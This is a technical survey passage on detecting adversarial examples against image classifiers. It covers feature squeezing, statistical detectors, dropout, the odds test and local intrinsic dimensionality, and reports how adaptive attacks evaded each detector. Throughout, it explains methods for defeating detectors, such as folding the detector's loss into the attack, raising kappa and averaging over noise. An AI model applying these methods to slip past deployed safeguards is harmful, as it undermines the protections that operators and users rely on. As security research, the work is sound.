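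The detector scores each filter by the total change it causes in the network's probabilities, and rejects the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images in their training half exceeded it. The table gives the share of oblivious CW examples the detector caught. In each pair, the first figure is for attacks that target the next class in the list, and the second is for attacks that target the least likely class.

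| Dataset | Threshold | False positives | CW L2 | CW L∞ | CW L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3% | 91%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

Cruder attacks evaded the detector more often. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, and the detector caught only 21% of its successful examples on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. The likely reason, according to *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, is that FGSM makes larger changes, while the CW attack's very small changes are easy for a filter to undo.

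### Feature squeezing against adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues themselves point out that a colour-depth filter has an obvious weakness when used alone. An attacker can submit an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. People see a plain grey square, but a 1-bit filter turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether attackers could also beat the filters with small changes to real images. They built the median filter into the network and ran a CW-style attack on the combined model. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for colour depth they used a cruder search. After each optimisation step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.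 The untargeted attacks succeeded on every image in all these cases, and the table gives their mean distortion.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour depth (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median filter | 1.29 | not tested |
| 5×5 median filter | 0.612 | not tested |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

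The median filters gave almost no protection. The 5×5 filter more than halved the distortion an attacker needed, probably because it wears away the thin pen strokes that identify a digit, much as the filter in the two-feature example removed all the evidence from the input (0, 2/3).

Reducing MNIST images to 1 bit per pixel did make attacks harder. Most pixels in these digits are already close to black or white, so the filter changes an ordinary image little, while an attacker has to push a pixel past 0.5 to have any effect. The distortion at 1 bit was 3.86, enough to flip about 60 of the 784 pixels if they started at pure black or white. The benefit disappears quickly at higher colour depths, with the distortion falling to 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.43 at 3.

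To beat the combined detector, He et al. ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both. They left the rounded version out of the gradient but included it when they calculated the detection score, and they kept only examples that scored below 0.3076. On CIFAR-10, the successful adversarial examples scored 0.168 on average, which is more normal by the detector's measure than the original images' average of 0.225.

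The two-feature example shows how evading a filter can also defeat the detector built on it. The filter moves the oblivious adversarial input from a score of 0 to 0.18, which gives a detection score of 0.09. It moves the adaptive one from −0.02 to 0, which gives a detection score of only 0.01. The adaptive attacker puts nearly all of the change where the filter has no effect, so the predictions before and after filtering are nearly the same.

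The table shows that, on CIFAR-10, the combined detector took less distortion to beat than its colour-depth filter alone. This is odd because an example that keeps nearly the same wrong prediction through every filter will almost always fool the colour-depth filter too. The colour-depth filter's figure of 0.945 is therefore too high, and the search for examples that fool it must have missed closer ones. The MNIST figure of 3.86 may be too high for the same reason. A later technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives attackers a usable gradient for steps such as rounding.

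### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues responded by running this attack on their own MNIST network, with their much stricter threshold of 0.0029. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks, and was 44% for attacks targeting the next class and 24% for those targeting the least likely class. Each image took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as with the ordinary CW attack. When they clipped the change to each pixel at 0.3, untargeted attacks succeeded on 1% of images and targeted attacks on none. They consider the clipped figures more realistic because, without a limit, the attack often produced unrecognisable or plainly suspicious images.

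The objection is partly justified. The successful examples had mean distortions between 2.80 and 4.67, which are large for a small grey image. A limit of 0.3 also suits the 1-bit filter well, because no pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 can then cross the cutoff. However, the attack that Xu and colleagues clipped minimises L2, and one designed for an L∞ limit would distribute its changes differently. The argument also depends on the images being nearly black and white. They ran no adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no suitable implementation of non-local means.

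Drawing the 1-bit cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised it back to 46.5%, but with larger distortions. When targeting the least likely class, this attacker succeeded 28.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original attack had against the fixed cutoff.

### Raising kappa

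An attacker can also beat feature squeezing without tailoring the attack to it. Xu and colleagues had tested the L2 attack with κ set to 10. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) kept the same detector and thresholds but raised κ. The table shows how often the ordinary untargeted CW attack then both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, on 100 images from each dataset.

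| Dataset | κ | Success | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Part of the reason is that the detector compares probabilities, and softmax probabilities barely change with the logits when a network is very confident. Suppose a filter halves the gap between two logits from 14 to 7. The wrong class's probability drops only from 99.9999% to 99.91%, and the detection score is 0.0018, below even the strict MNIST threshold. At a high κ, a filter can therefore halve the logit gap without the detector flagging the image.

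Sharma and Chen's description of the visual distortion as minimal understates it at the top of the range. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 2.83 spread evenly would change every value by 13 brightness levels out of 255. At κ = 30, though, the attack evades the detector on 78% of images with a quarter of that distortion. On MNIST at κ = 20, EAD, a version of the CW attack that also penalises L1 distortion, succeeded on 80% of images, compared with 15% for the CW attack.

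Testing a defence at a single low κ is therefore incomplete even against an oblivious attacker. A tester should raise κ until the attack succeeds or the images no longer look like the originals, and report the distortion at each step.

### Choosing a threshold and a filter strength

A stronger filter removes more of the attacker's change, but it also damages ordinary images. Without a filter, Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 94.8% of ordinary images correctly. Reducing the colour depth to 5 bits restored the right label on 40% of CW L2 examples aimed at the next class and lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, to 94.6%. Reducing it to 4 bits restored 84% and lowered accuracy to 93.1%. The 2×2 median filter restored 87% but lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

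Damage to ordinary images also makes a detector less effective, because it forces the threshold up. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with each colour depth as the only filter and the threshold set for the same target of 5% false positives. The CW column again refers to the L2 attack aimed at the next class.

| Colour depth | Threshold | CW examples detected | Detected over all 11 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
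| 1 bit | 1.9997 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 bits | 1.9967 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 bits | 1.7822 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 bits | 0.7930 | 94% | 45% |
| 5 bits | 0.3301 | 81% | 31% |

With 1 or 2 bits, ordinary images change so much that the threshold has to be close to its maximum of 2, and the detector misses almost all attacks. With 5 bits, the threshold can be low, but the filter leaves more of the attacks intact. The best setting is between these and depends on the dataset, the network and the attack.

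The combined detector's CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is also very loose. If filtering changes an image's two leading probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.65), the image scores 1.1 and passes, even though its predicted label has changed. An adaptive attacker therefore doesn't need to make the predictions before and after filtering match closely.

Lowering the detector's false-positive rate makes it miss more attacks. To compare feature squeezing with MagNet, the auto-encoder defence by Meng and Chen, Xu and colleagues matched MagNet's false-positive rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then caught 79% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, down from 98%, and 62% on CIFAR-10, down from 85%. All of these attacks were oblivious, meaning that the attacker did not know about the detector. Only the MNIST false-positive rate meets Carlini and Wagner's standard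 of well below 1%.

Researchers still use settings that allow many more false positives. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes feature squeezing as a baseline, with a 2×2 median filter and a threshold set for a 20% false-positive rate on the training data. At that rate the system rejects one ordinary image in five, so this baseline's detection rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

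### Adapting the filter to the image

If no single strength suits every image, a defender can choose the strength image by image. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, base the choice on entropy, a measure of how varied an image's brightness levels are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image of a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, Liang and colleagues average the entropies of the three colour channels.

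They chose this approach after finding that no fixed number of brightness levels worked for both digits and photographs. Two levels worked best on MNIST. On ImageNet, the detector caught 94% of FGSM examples with two levels, but only 58% of the images it rejected were adversarial. With ten levels, 95% of the rejected images were adversarial, but the detector caught only 67% of the FGSM examples.

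The finished filter rounds an image to two levels if its entropy is below 4 and to four levels if it is between 4 and 5. Above 5, it rounds to six levels, smooths a copy of the rounded image, and keeps the rounded or smoothed value for each pixel, whichever is closer to the original. The detector rejects an image whenever filtering changes its label, so it needs no score threshold.

When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial examples from three families of attack, and 97.81% of the images it rejected were adversarial. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 96.39%, but this applies only when adversarial and ordinary images are equally common. The false-positive rate was 2.13%, so if 1% of images were adversarial, only 31% of the rejected images would be adversarial.

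The CW part of the test used κ values from 0 to 4. Over that range, detection on MNIST fell from 98.89% to 96.38%. Feature squeezing had also done well at low κ and failed only at values far above 4, so this test gives little information about attackers who use a much higher κ.

Liang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the filter, using 1,000 MNIST images. They modified the CW attack to accept an altered image only if the classifier gave it the same wrong label before and after filtering. The attack succeeded on 67.37% of the images. They consider this a clear improvement on earlier detectors, which attackers who knew about them had beaten almost every time.

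A better explanation is that the attack was weak. It checks the filtered label but doesn't use a gradient from the filter to guide its search. For low-entropy images, such as most digits, the filter is also nearly the same as a 1-bit colour-depth filter. That filter failed against He and colleagues' attack on every MNIST image they tried, even when combined with a median filter and a limit on the detection score. The networks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 32.63% of images that survived Liang and colleagues' attack are poor evidence of robustness.

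Adapting the filter to the image also lets the attacker influence which filter is used, because the system computes the entropy from the submitted image. If four fifths of a digit's pixels are pure black, spreading them evenly over the 16 darkest levels would add 3.2 to the entropy, at a distortion of about 0.9. For many digits, this could be enough to make the system switch from two levels to four, which is a weaker filter.

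### Adding noise before comparing predictions

Other detectors add random noise and check whether the prediction changes. In the two-feature example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature produces noise in the score with a standard deviation of 0.32. An adversarial input made with κ = 0 is on the decision boundary, so the noise restores the correct label in half of draws. With κ = 1, the noise restores it in fewer than one in a thousand draws. Noise five times as strong would restore it in 26% of draws, but would mislabel the original input in 10% of draws.

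*Detecting C&W Adversarial Images Based on Noise Addition-Then-Denoising* (2021) tries to avoid this trade-off. Its detector adds stronger noise to high-confidence adversarial images, then removes noise with a neural network called FFDNet to limit the harm to ordinary images. It rejects an image if the classifier's label changes after this treatment. On ImageNet, the detector achieved higher F1 scores than earlier methods against targeted and untargeted C&W images generated on three standard classifiers. But these attacks targeted only the classifier, and fixed filters also did well against such attacks.

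*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) considers attackers who don't know about the detector and attackers who do. The detector measures how far the prediction moves when Gaussian noise is added to an image. Against unaware attackers, this measure separated adversarial from real ImageNet images perfectly. An aware attacker can minimise the average loss over many noise samples during the search, which favours images that keep their wrong label under noise. The detector therefore also counts how many steps it takes to push an image to the decision boundary.

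### Filters and auto-encoders from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals often include only the oblivious test. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the noise method to medical scans. Its test procedure adds the noise after the attack, so the attacker cannot allow for the noise.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six filters on three ImageNet classifiers: the larger ResNet50, and MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are designed for small devices. They used only FGSM and state that their attacker doesn't know about the filters. Even so, at the smallest perturbation the best filter restored the correct label on only 52% of images for ResNet50 and 26% for MobileNetV2. No filter restored more than 0.6% for EfficientNetB0, although this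 result is less certain because of an input-scaling problem that affected their image-quality measurements.

Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters as detectors instead, because on EfficientNetB0 filtering often changed the predictions for ordinary images and rarely corrected those for adversarial ones. Yet their proposed rule rejects images whose predictions change a lot. If filtering disturbs ordinary images more than adversarial ones, as they argue, the rule will tend to reject the wrong images. Feature squeezing depends on filtering changing the predictions for adversarial images more than those for ordinary ones.

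Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a small auto-encoder to clean traffic images for a network that locates vehicles. They attacked the network with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics texture generated without using the network's gradients. The attack lowered the network's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for locating objects, from 0.289 to 0.164, and the auto-encoder raised it only to 0.170. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address attackers who know about the auto-encoder, and that the defence may still need testing against gradient-based attacks such as CW.

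## Testing statistical detectors

Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples by measuring how much a filter changes the network's prediction. Other detectors look for a statistical property that adversarial examples have and ordinary images lack, such as odd pixel patterns or unstable logits. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including the mean-blur detector, and evaded all of them.

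CW examples evade detectors for two reasons. One is that the changes are tiny. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the mean distortion was 0.169, which comes to less than one brightness level per value when spread evenly, so a statistic computed from the pixels has little to measure. The other is that an attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the attack's loss. In slides on the study, Carlini and Wagner write this joint problem in its simplest form:

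minimise d(x, x′) + L(x′) + M(x′)

Here d is the distance from the original image x, L is the classifier's loss and M is the detector's loss. The hard part is choosing an M that gradient descent can reduce.

### The ten-detector study

Carlini and Wagner used the targeted L2 attack. The table covers the nine detectors other than the blur, and an arrow shows how the mean distortion rose from the undefended network to the defended one.

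| Detector | Oblivious attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network, reads the image | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network, reads inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
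| Classifier limited to the main components | Not tested | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Fails on both datasets | Not needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Fails on both datasets | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times higher, at 1.1 |

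Carlini and Wagner had to write their own versions of seven of the ten detectors because the inventors had not released code. The original detectors might therefore do better in some of the oblivious tests.

### Second networks

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues give the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples and retrain it on both ordinary and adversarial images. Zhitao Gong and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to tell the two kinds of image apart. Both detectors did well against oblivious attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of CW examples.

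The extra class calls for no new attack. The retrained network is a classifier with one more label, and the CW attack can aim at any of the other labels as usual. For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function G. The classifier has N classes and logits Z_F, and the detector's output Z_D is positive when it judges the image adversarial:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

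G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 3 and 0. If Z_D is 0.2, the extra entry is 1.2 × 5 = 6, the largest of the four, so G labels the image adversarial. If Z_D is −0.2, the extra entry is 4, so G returns the first class. This works only if the largest logit is positive. The CW attack runs on G as though its entries were the logits of a single network. Any image that G assigns to the target class fools the classifier and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner kept G mostly linear so that a single value of c would work throughout the search.

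The detector built by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues takes its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. It detected 99% of examples from simpler attacks, but did much worse against the CW attack. Carlini and Wagner found it very sensitive to training choices, so a better-trained version may exist. The white-box attack raised the distortion by 34%, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

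Keeping the detector's weights secret hardly helped. In a grey-box test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a network with an extra class on each half, and attacked one network using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as on undefended networks, with a mean distortion of 5.3 compared with 5.1 for the undefended networks.

### Principal components and the border of MNIST

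Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which a set of images varies by how much the images vary along each. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last components, along which ordinary images barely vary. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern in CW examples on MNIST.

They traced it to the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0, and the last components consist largely of those pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Nothing in the CW attack keeps the border pixels at 0, and it often makes them slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 images have no blank border, and their components did not differ detectably between adversarial and ordinary images.

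In the two-feature classifier, an attacker can evade this detector with only slightly more distortion. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every ordinary input, like a border pixel. The CW attack, ignoring pixel limits, moves (2/3, 0) to (0.067, −0.2). A detector that rejects any input with a non-zero x₂ catches this. An attacker who knows the rule changes only x₁ and moves the input to (0, 0), which raises the distortion from 0.632 to 0.667, or about 5%.

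Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first K principal components of each image, so that an attacker could not exploit the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers. The hardest to fool used 25 components and required nearly three times the distortion of the version with all 784. But these were small, fully connected networks, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner projected images onto the first principal components and then used a convolutional network, the projection added no robustness, so the earlier gain depended on a weak baseline. The adversarial examples from these experiments also evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, because they leave the last components unchanged.

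Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied principal component analysis to the inner layers of a network. Their detector is a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, and it rejects an image if any of them classifies it as adversarial. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of the examples from an older attack with no false positives. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the first classifier caught only 62% of CW examples on MNIST, with 37% false positives. False positives accumulated along the chain, so the full detector rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

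### Testing whole batches

Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical test of whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. A tester measures the discrepancy between the batches, then repeatedly shuffles all the images into two new batches and measures it again. If few of the shuffled pairs differ as much as the original pair, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

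The test could not tell CW examples from ordinary images, even though judging a whole batch should be easier than judging one image. It failed on MNIST with batches of 100, and on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 images in the test set. Carlini and Wagner conclude that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. Later tests that instead measure how logits respond to noise catch nearly all examples from ordinary attacks.

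### Kernel density

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that examines the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. For an image x that the network labels t, it measures how close x is to the training images of class t:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σₛ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here Xₜ is the set of those training images, s runs over its members, h gives the values in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density falls with distance. The detector rejects images with a low density. (The published version of the ten-detector study omits the minus sign, without which the most distant images would count most.)

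On CIFAR-10, 80% of CW examples had a higher density than the images they came from. No threshold on this score could separate the two groups, because the score usually ranks them the wrong way round. On MNIST the detector did catch oblivious attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density:

minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0)

The term ℓ is the usual gap between logits. The threshold ε is the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty disappears once an adversarial example has a higher density than half of them. The logarithm also makes the penalty easier to work with, because a density of e⁻²⁰ is almost zero and has an almost flat slope, while its negative logarithm is 20 and falls steadily as the density rises.

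The attack first found an ordinary CW example, which the detector usually caught, and then minimised the joint loss starting from that image. Using two stages allows one value of c for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector. The attack still worked when the density was estimated from 100 random training images. An attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded at the same distortion.

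The resulting distortion of 3.81 is equivalent to changing every MNIST pixel by about 35 brightness levels, and people begin to notice changes of this size. Kernel density therefore has some value on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it acts there much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The defender runs the image through the network L times with different neurons missing and measures how much the probabilities vary:

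U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), U is 0. If half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The detector rejects an image if U exceeds a threshold τ, which was 0.02 in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test.

The first attack on the detector reused G, with U(x) − τ in place of Z_D(x), but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. U depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of the constant c worked throughout the search. The Carlini and Wagner attack had been unreliable on undefended networks for the same reason when its loss used a difference between probabilities.

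The successful attack leaves U out. It draws K random dropout patterns, holds them fixed, and adds up the ordinary logit losses of the K resulting networks:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ(Zⱼ, x′), for j = 1, …, K

If all K networks give the target label, a newly drawn pattern will very probably give it too, so the predictions will vary little. This attack succeeded on 98% of images. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector stops most white-box attacks.

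Dropout made the attack harder because an adversarial example has to fool many versions of the network, which is nearly as difficult as making one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner regard the dropout detector as the only one they did not completely break, and they consider randomness the most promising direction for further work. They also call its distortion of 3.68 on MNIST the largest that any of the detectors required, although they report a higher figure for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, the distortion of 1.1 is about five brightness levels per value, which is still too small for people to see.

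### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made a stronger case for randomness in *The Odds are Odd*. They argued that common attacks fit their changes too closely to one image. Adding noise partly undoes the change and moves the logits back towards the correct class, even when the predicted label stays wrong.

For an image that the network labels y, the test calculates how much noise η raises the logit of each other class i relative to that of y, averaged over many draws:

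Δᵢ(x) = E[Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)ᵧ] + Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ

Suppose an adversarial image has a logit of 8 for the wrong label and 5 for the correct one. If noise changes these to 6 and 5.5 on average, Δ for the correct class is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. An ordinary image might score 0.3. The test standardises the scores for each pair of classes and rejects the image if any score exceeds its threshold. The test depends on the network being non-linear. In the two-feature classifier, which is linear, zero-mean noise averages out exactly, so every input scores 0.

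On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples with 0.2% false positives, and on five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% of L2 CW examples with 4.8% false positives. Roth and colleagues also tried the test against an attacker who knew about it and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. It still caught 71.4% of this attacker's examples on their largest CIFAR-10 network, with 4.5% false positives. They compared this with the dropout detector, which had caught only 2% of examples from an aware attacker.

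Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why that attacker failed. The score Δ adds the averaged gap under noise to the network's original confidence in its label. CW examples have low confidence but lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label, which makes the noise term large. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, so its examples have abnormally high confidence. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the noise term but doesn't correct this high confidence.

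Their attack aims for normal logits. It picks an ordinary image xₜ from another class and looks for a small change that minimises

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the odds test caught only 17% of the adversarial images. A version of the test that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new loss over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the test's false-positive rate on ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, which is the right technique for a randomised defence, but they had applied it to the wrong loss.

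Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently reached the same result in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Their attack makes an adversarial example's logits match the average logits of ordinary images in the target class, both with and without noise. At a false-positive rate of 5% and one of the noise levels they tested, the odds test caught 99.9% of examples made with the CW loss, 48.8% of those made by averaging that loss over noise, and 2.2% of those made to imitate ordinary logits.

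Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. They trained a small network on the logits of these new adversarial examples, and it caught 62.7% of them. Adding this network to the attacker's loss reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. Repeatedly retraining the detector against new attacks raised the rate only to 2.9%. They conclude that logits do not fundamentally distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. Their experiments support this for the CIFAR-10 network they used, which was not trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that logits are much harder to imitate when the classifier has had such training, and leave open how well the odds test would work on that kind of classifier.

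*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* proposes a detector that combines noise with a count of the steps needed to reach the decision boundary. This detector was also broken, but that required an attack designed specifically for it.

### Distance to neighbours and to the boundary

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an image's neighbours are spread around it. Xingjun Ma and colleagues found that it was higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of ordinary images, the estimate is

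LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹

An image has a higher LID when it is about equally far from all its neighbours. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The detector calculates LID from the activations at several of the network's layers and combines the values with logistic regression.

Ma and colleagues added an LID penalty to the CW attack and reported that the modified attack never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, regard this as a warning sign, because an attack with no limit on distortion should be able to succeed. They found that the gradient of LID accounts only for the image's current neighbours. Those neighbours change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient points in a poor direction.

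They beat the detector without using LID in the attack. High-confidence adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, within an L∞ limit of 0.015, reduced its accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of ordinary images. (Their summary table instead lists an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031.) Ma and colleagues had told them that LID was meant for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence, but the result shows that only some attacks produce examples with a high LID.

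In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) base their detector on how close CW examples lie to the decision boundary. Near the boundary, the network's confidence in its label is low, so the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is large. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, their full detector had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.98 against most attacks, which means that a random adversarial image had about a 98% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one.

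This trait also depends on how the attacker runs the attack. In the two-feature classifier, the gradient has length √10 · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted label. The length is 0.38 for the original input, which has a score of 2, and 1.58 for a CW example on the boundary. With κ = 2, the adversarial input has a score of −2, and its gradient has the same length as the original's. This doubles the distortion from 0.632 to 1.265.

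Li and colleagues saw that examples from L∞ attacks often lack the large gradient. Roth and colleagues had measured PGD examples as slightly further from the nearest boundary than ordinary images (0.37 versus 0.27). To cover L∞ attacks, Li and colleagues added a second network that reads the pixels, similar to Gong and colleagues' detector, which the CW attack had already evaded. They report promising robustness to white-box attacks, but the argument from distance to the boundary applies only to attackers who stop at the boundary.

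### From a detector to a classifier

Although researchers often assume that detection is easier, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance.

The theorem uses a strict definition of success. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Given a detector that is robust on 90% of images at distance ε, Tramèr constructs a classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on at least 90% at distance ε/2. The classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

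1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 will find an image, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds some other image x′, then by the triangle inequality x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust on x at that distance, so any label it gives x′ must be correct.

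A one-dimensional example illustrates the factor of two. Suppose class A has a single image at 0, class B has one at 1, and the detector accepts only those two points. The detector is robust at a distance of 0.9 because it rejects either image if it is moved by that much or less. If an attacker moves the A image to 0.4, the classifier searches from −0.05 to 0.85, finds the accepted point at 0, and returns A. If the attacker moves it to 0.6, the nearest accepted point is B's, but a move of 0.6 exceeds the guaranteed distance of 0.45. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

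The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within ε/2. If the detector accepted a wrongly labelled x̂ at distance ε from x, the midpoint between them would have the same wrong label. This is impossible because the midpoint is only ε/2 from x, and the classifier is robust at that distance. However, the detector also rejects a correctly labelled ordinary image if some change of at most ε/2 would alter its label.

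Searching every nearby image is impractical for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a fast classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. The classifier it constructs needs no training data beyond the detector's, and the evidence so far suggests that data limits robustness more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones. If a claimed detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, then either the detector is a major breakthrough or the claim is mistaken.

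Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he took the robust error to be at most the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested with an L2 limit of 4, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%. They add up to 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2, but the best one he knew of had 10%. The table applies the same comparison to detectors already described, using the best classifiers of the time.

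| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
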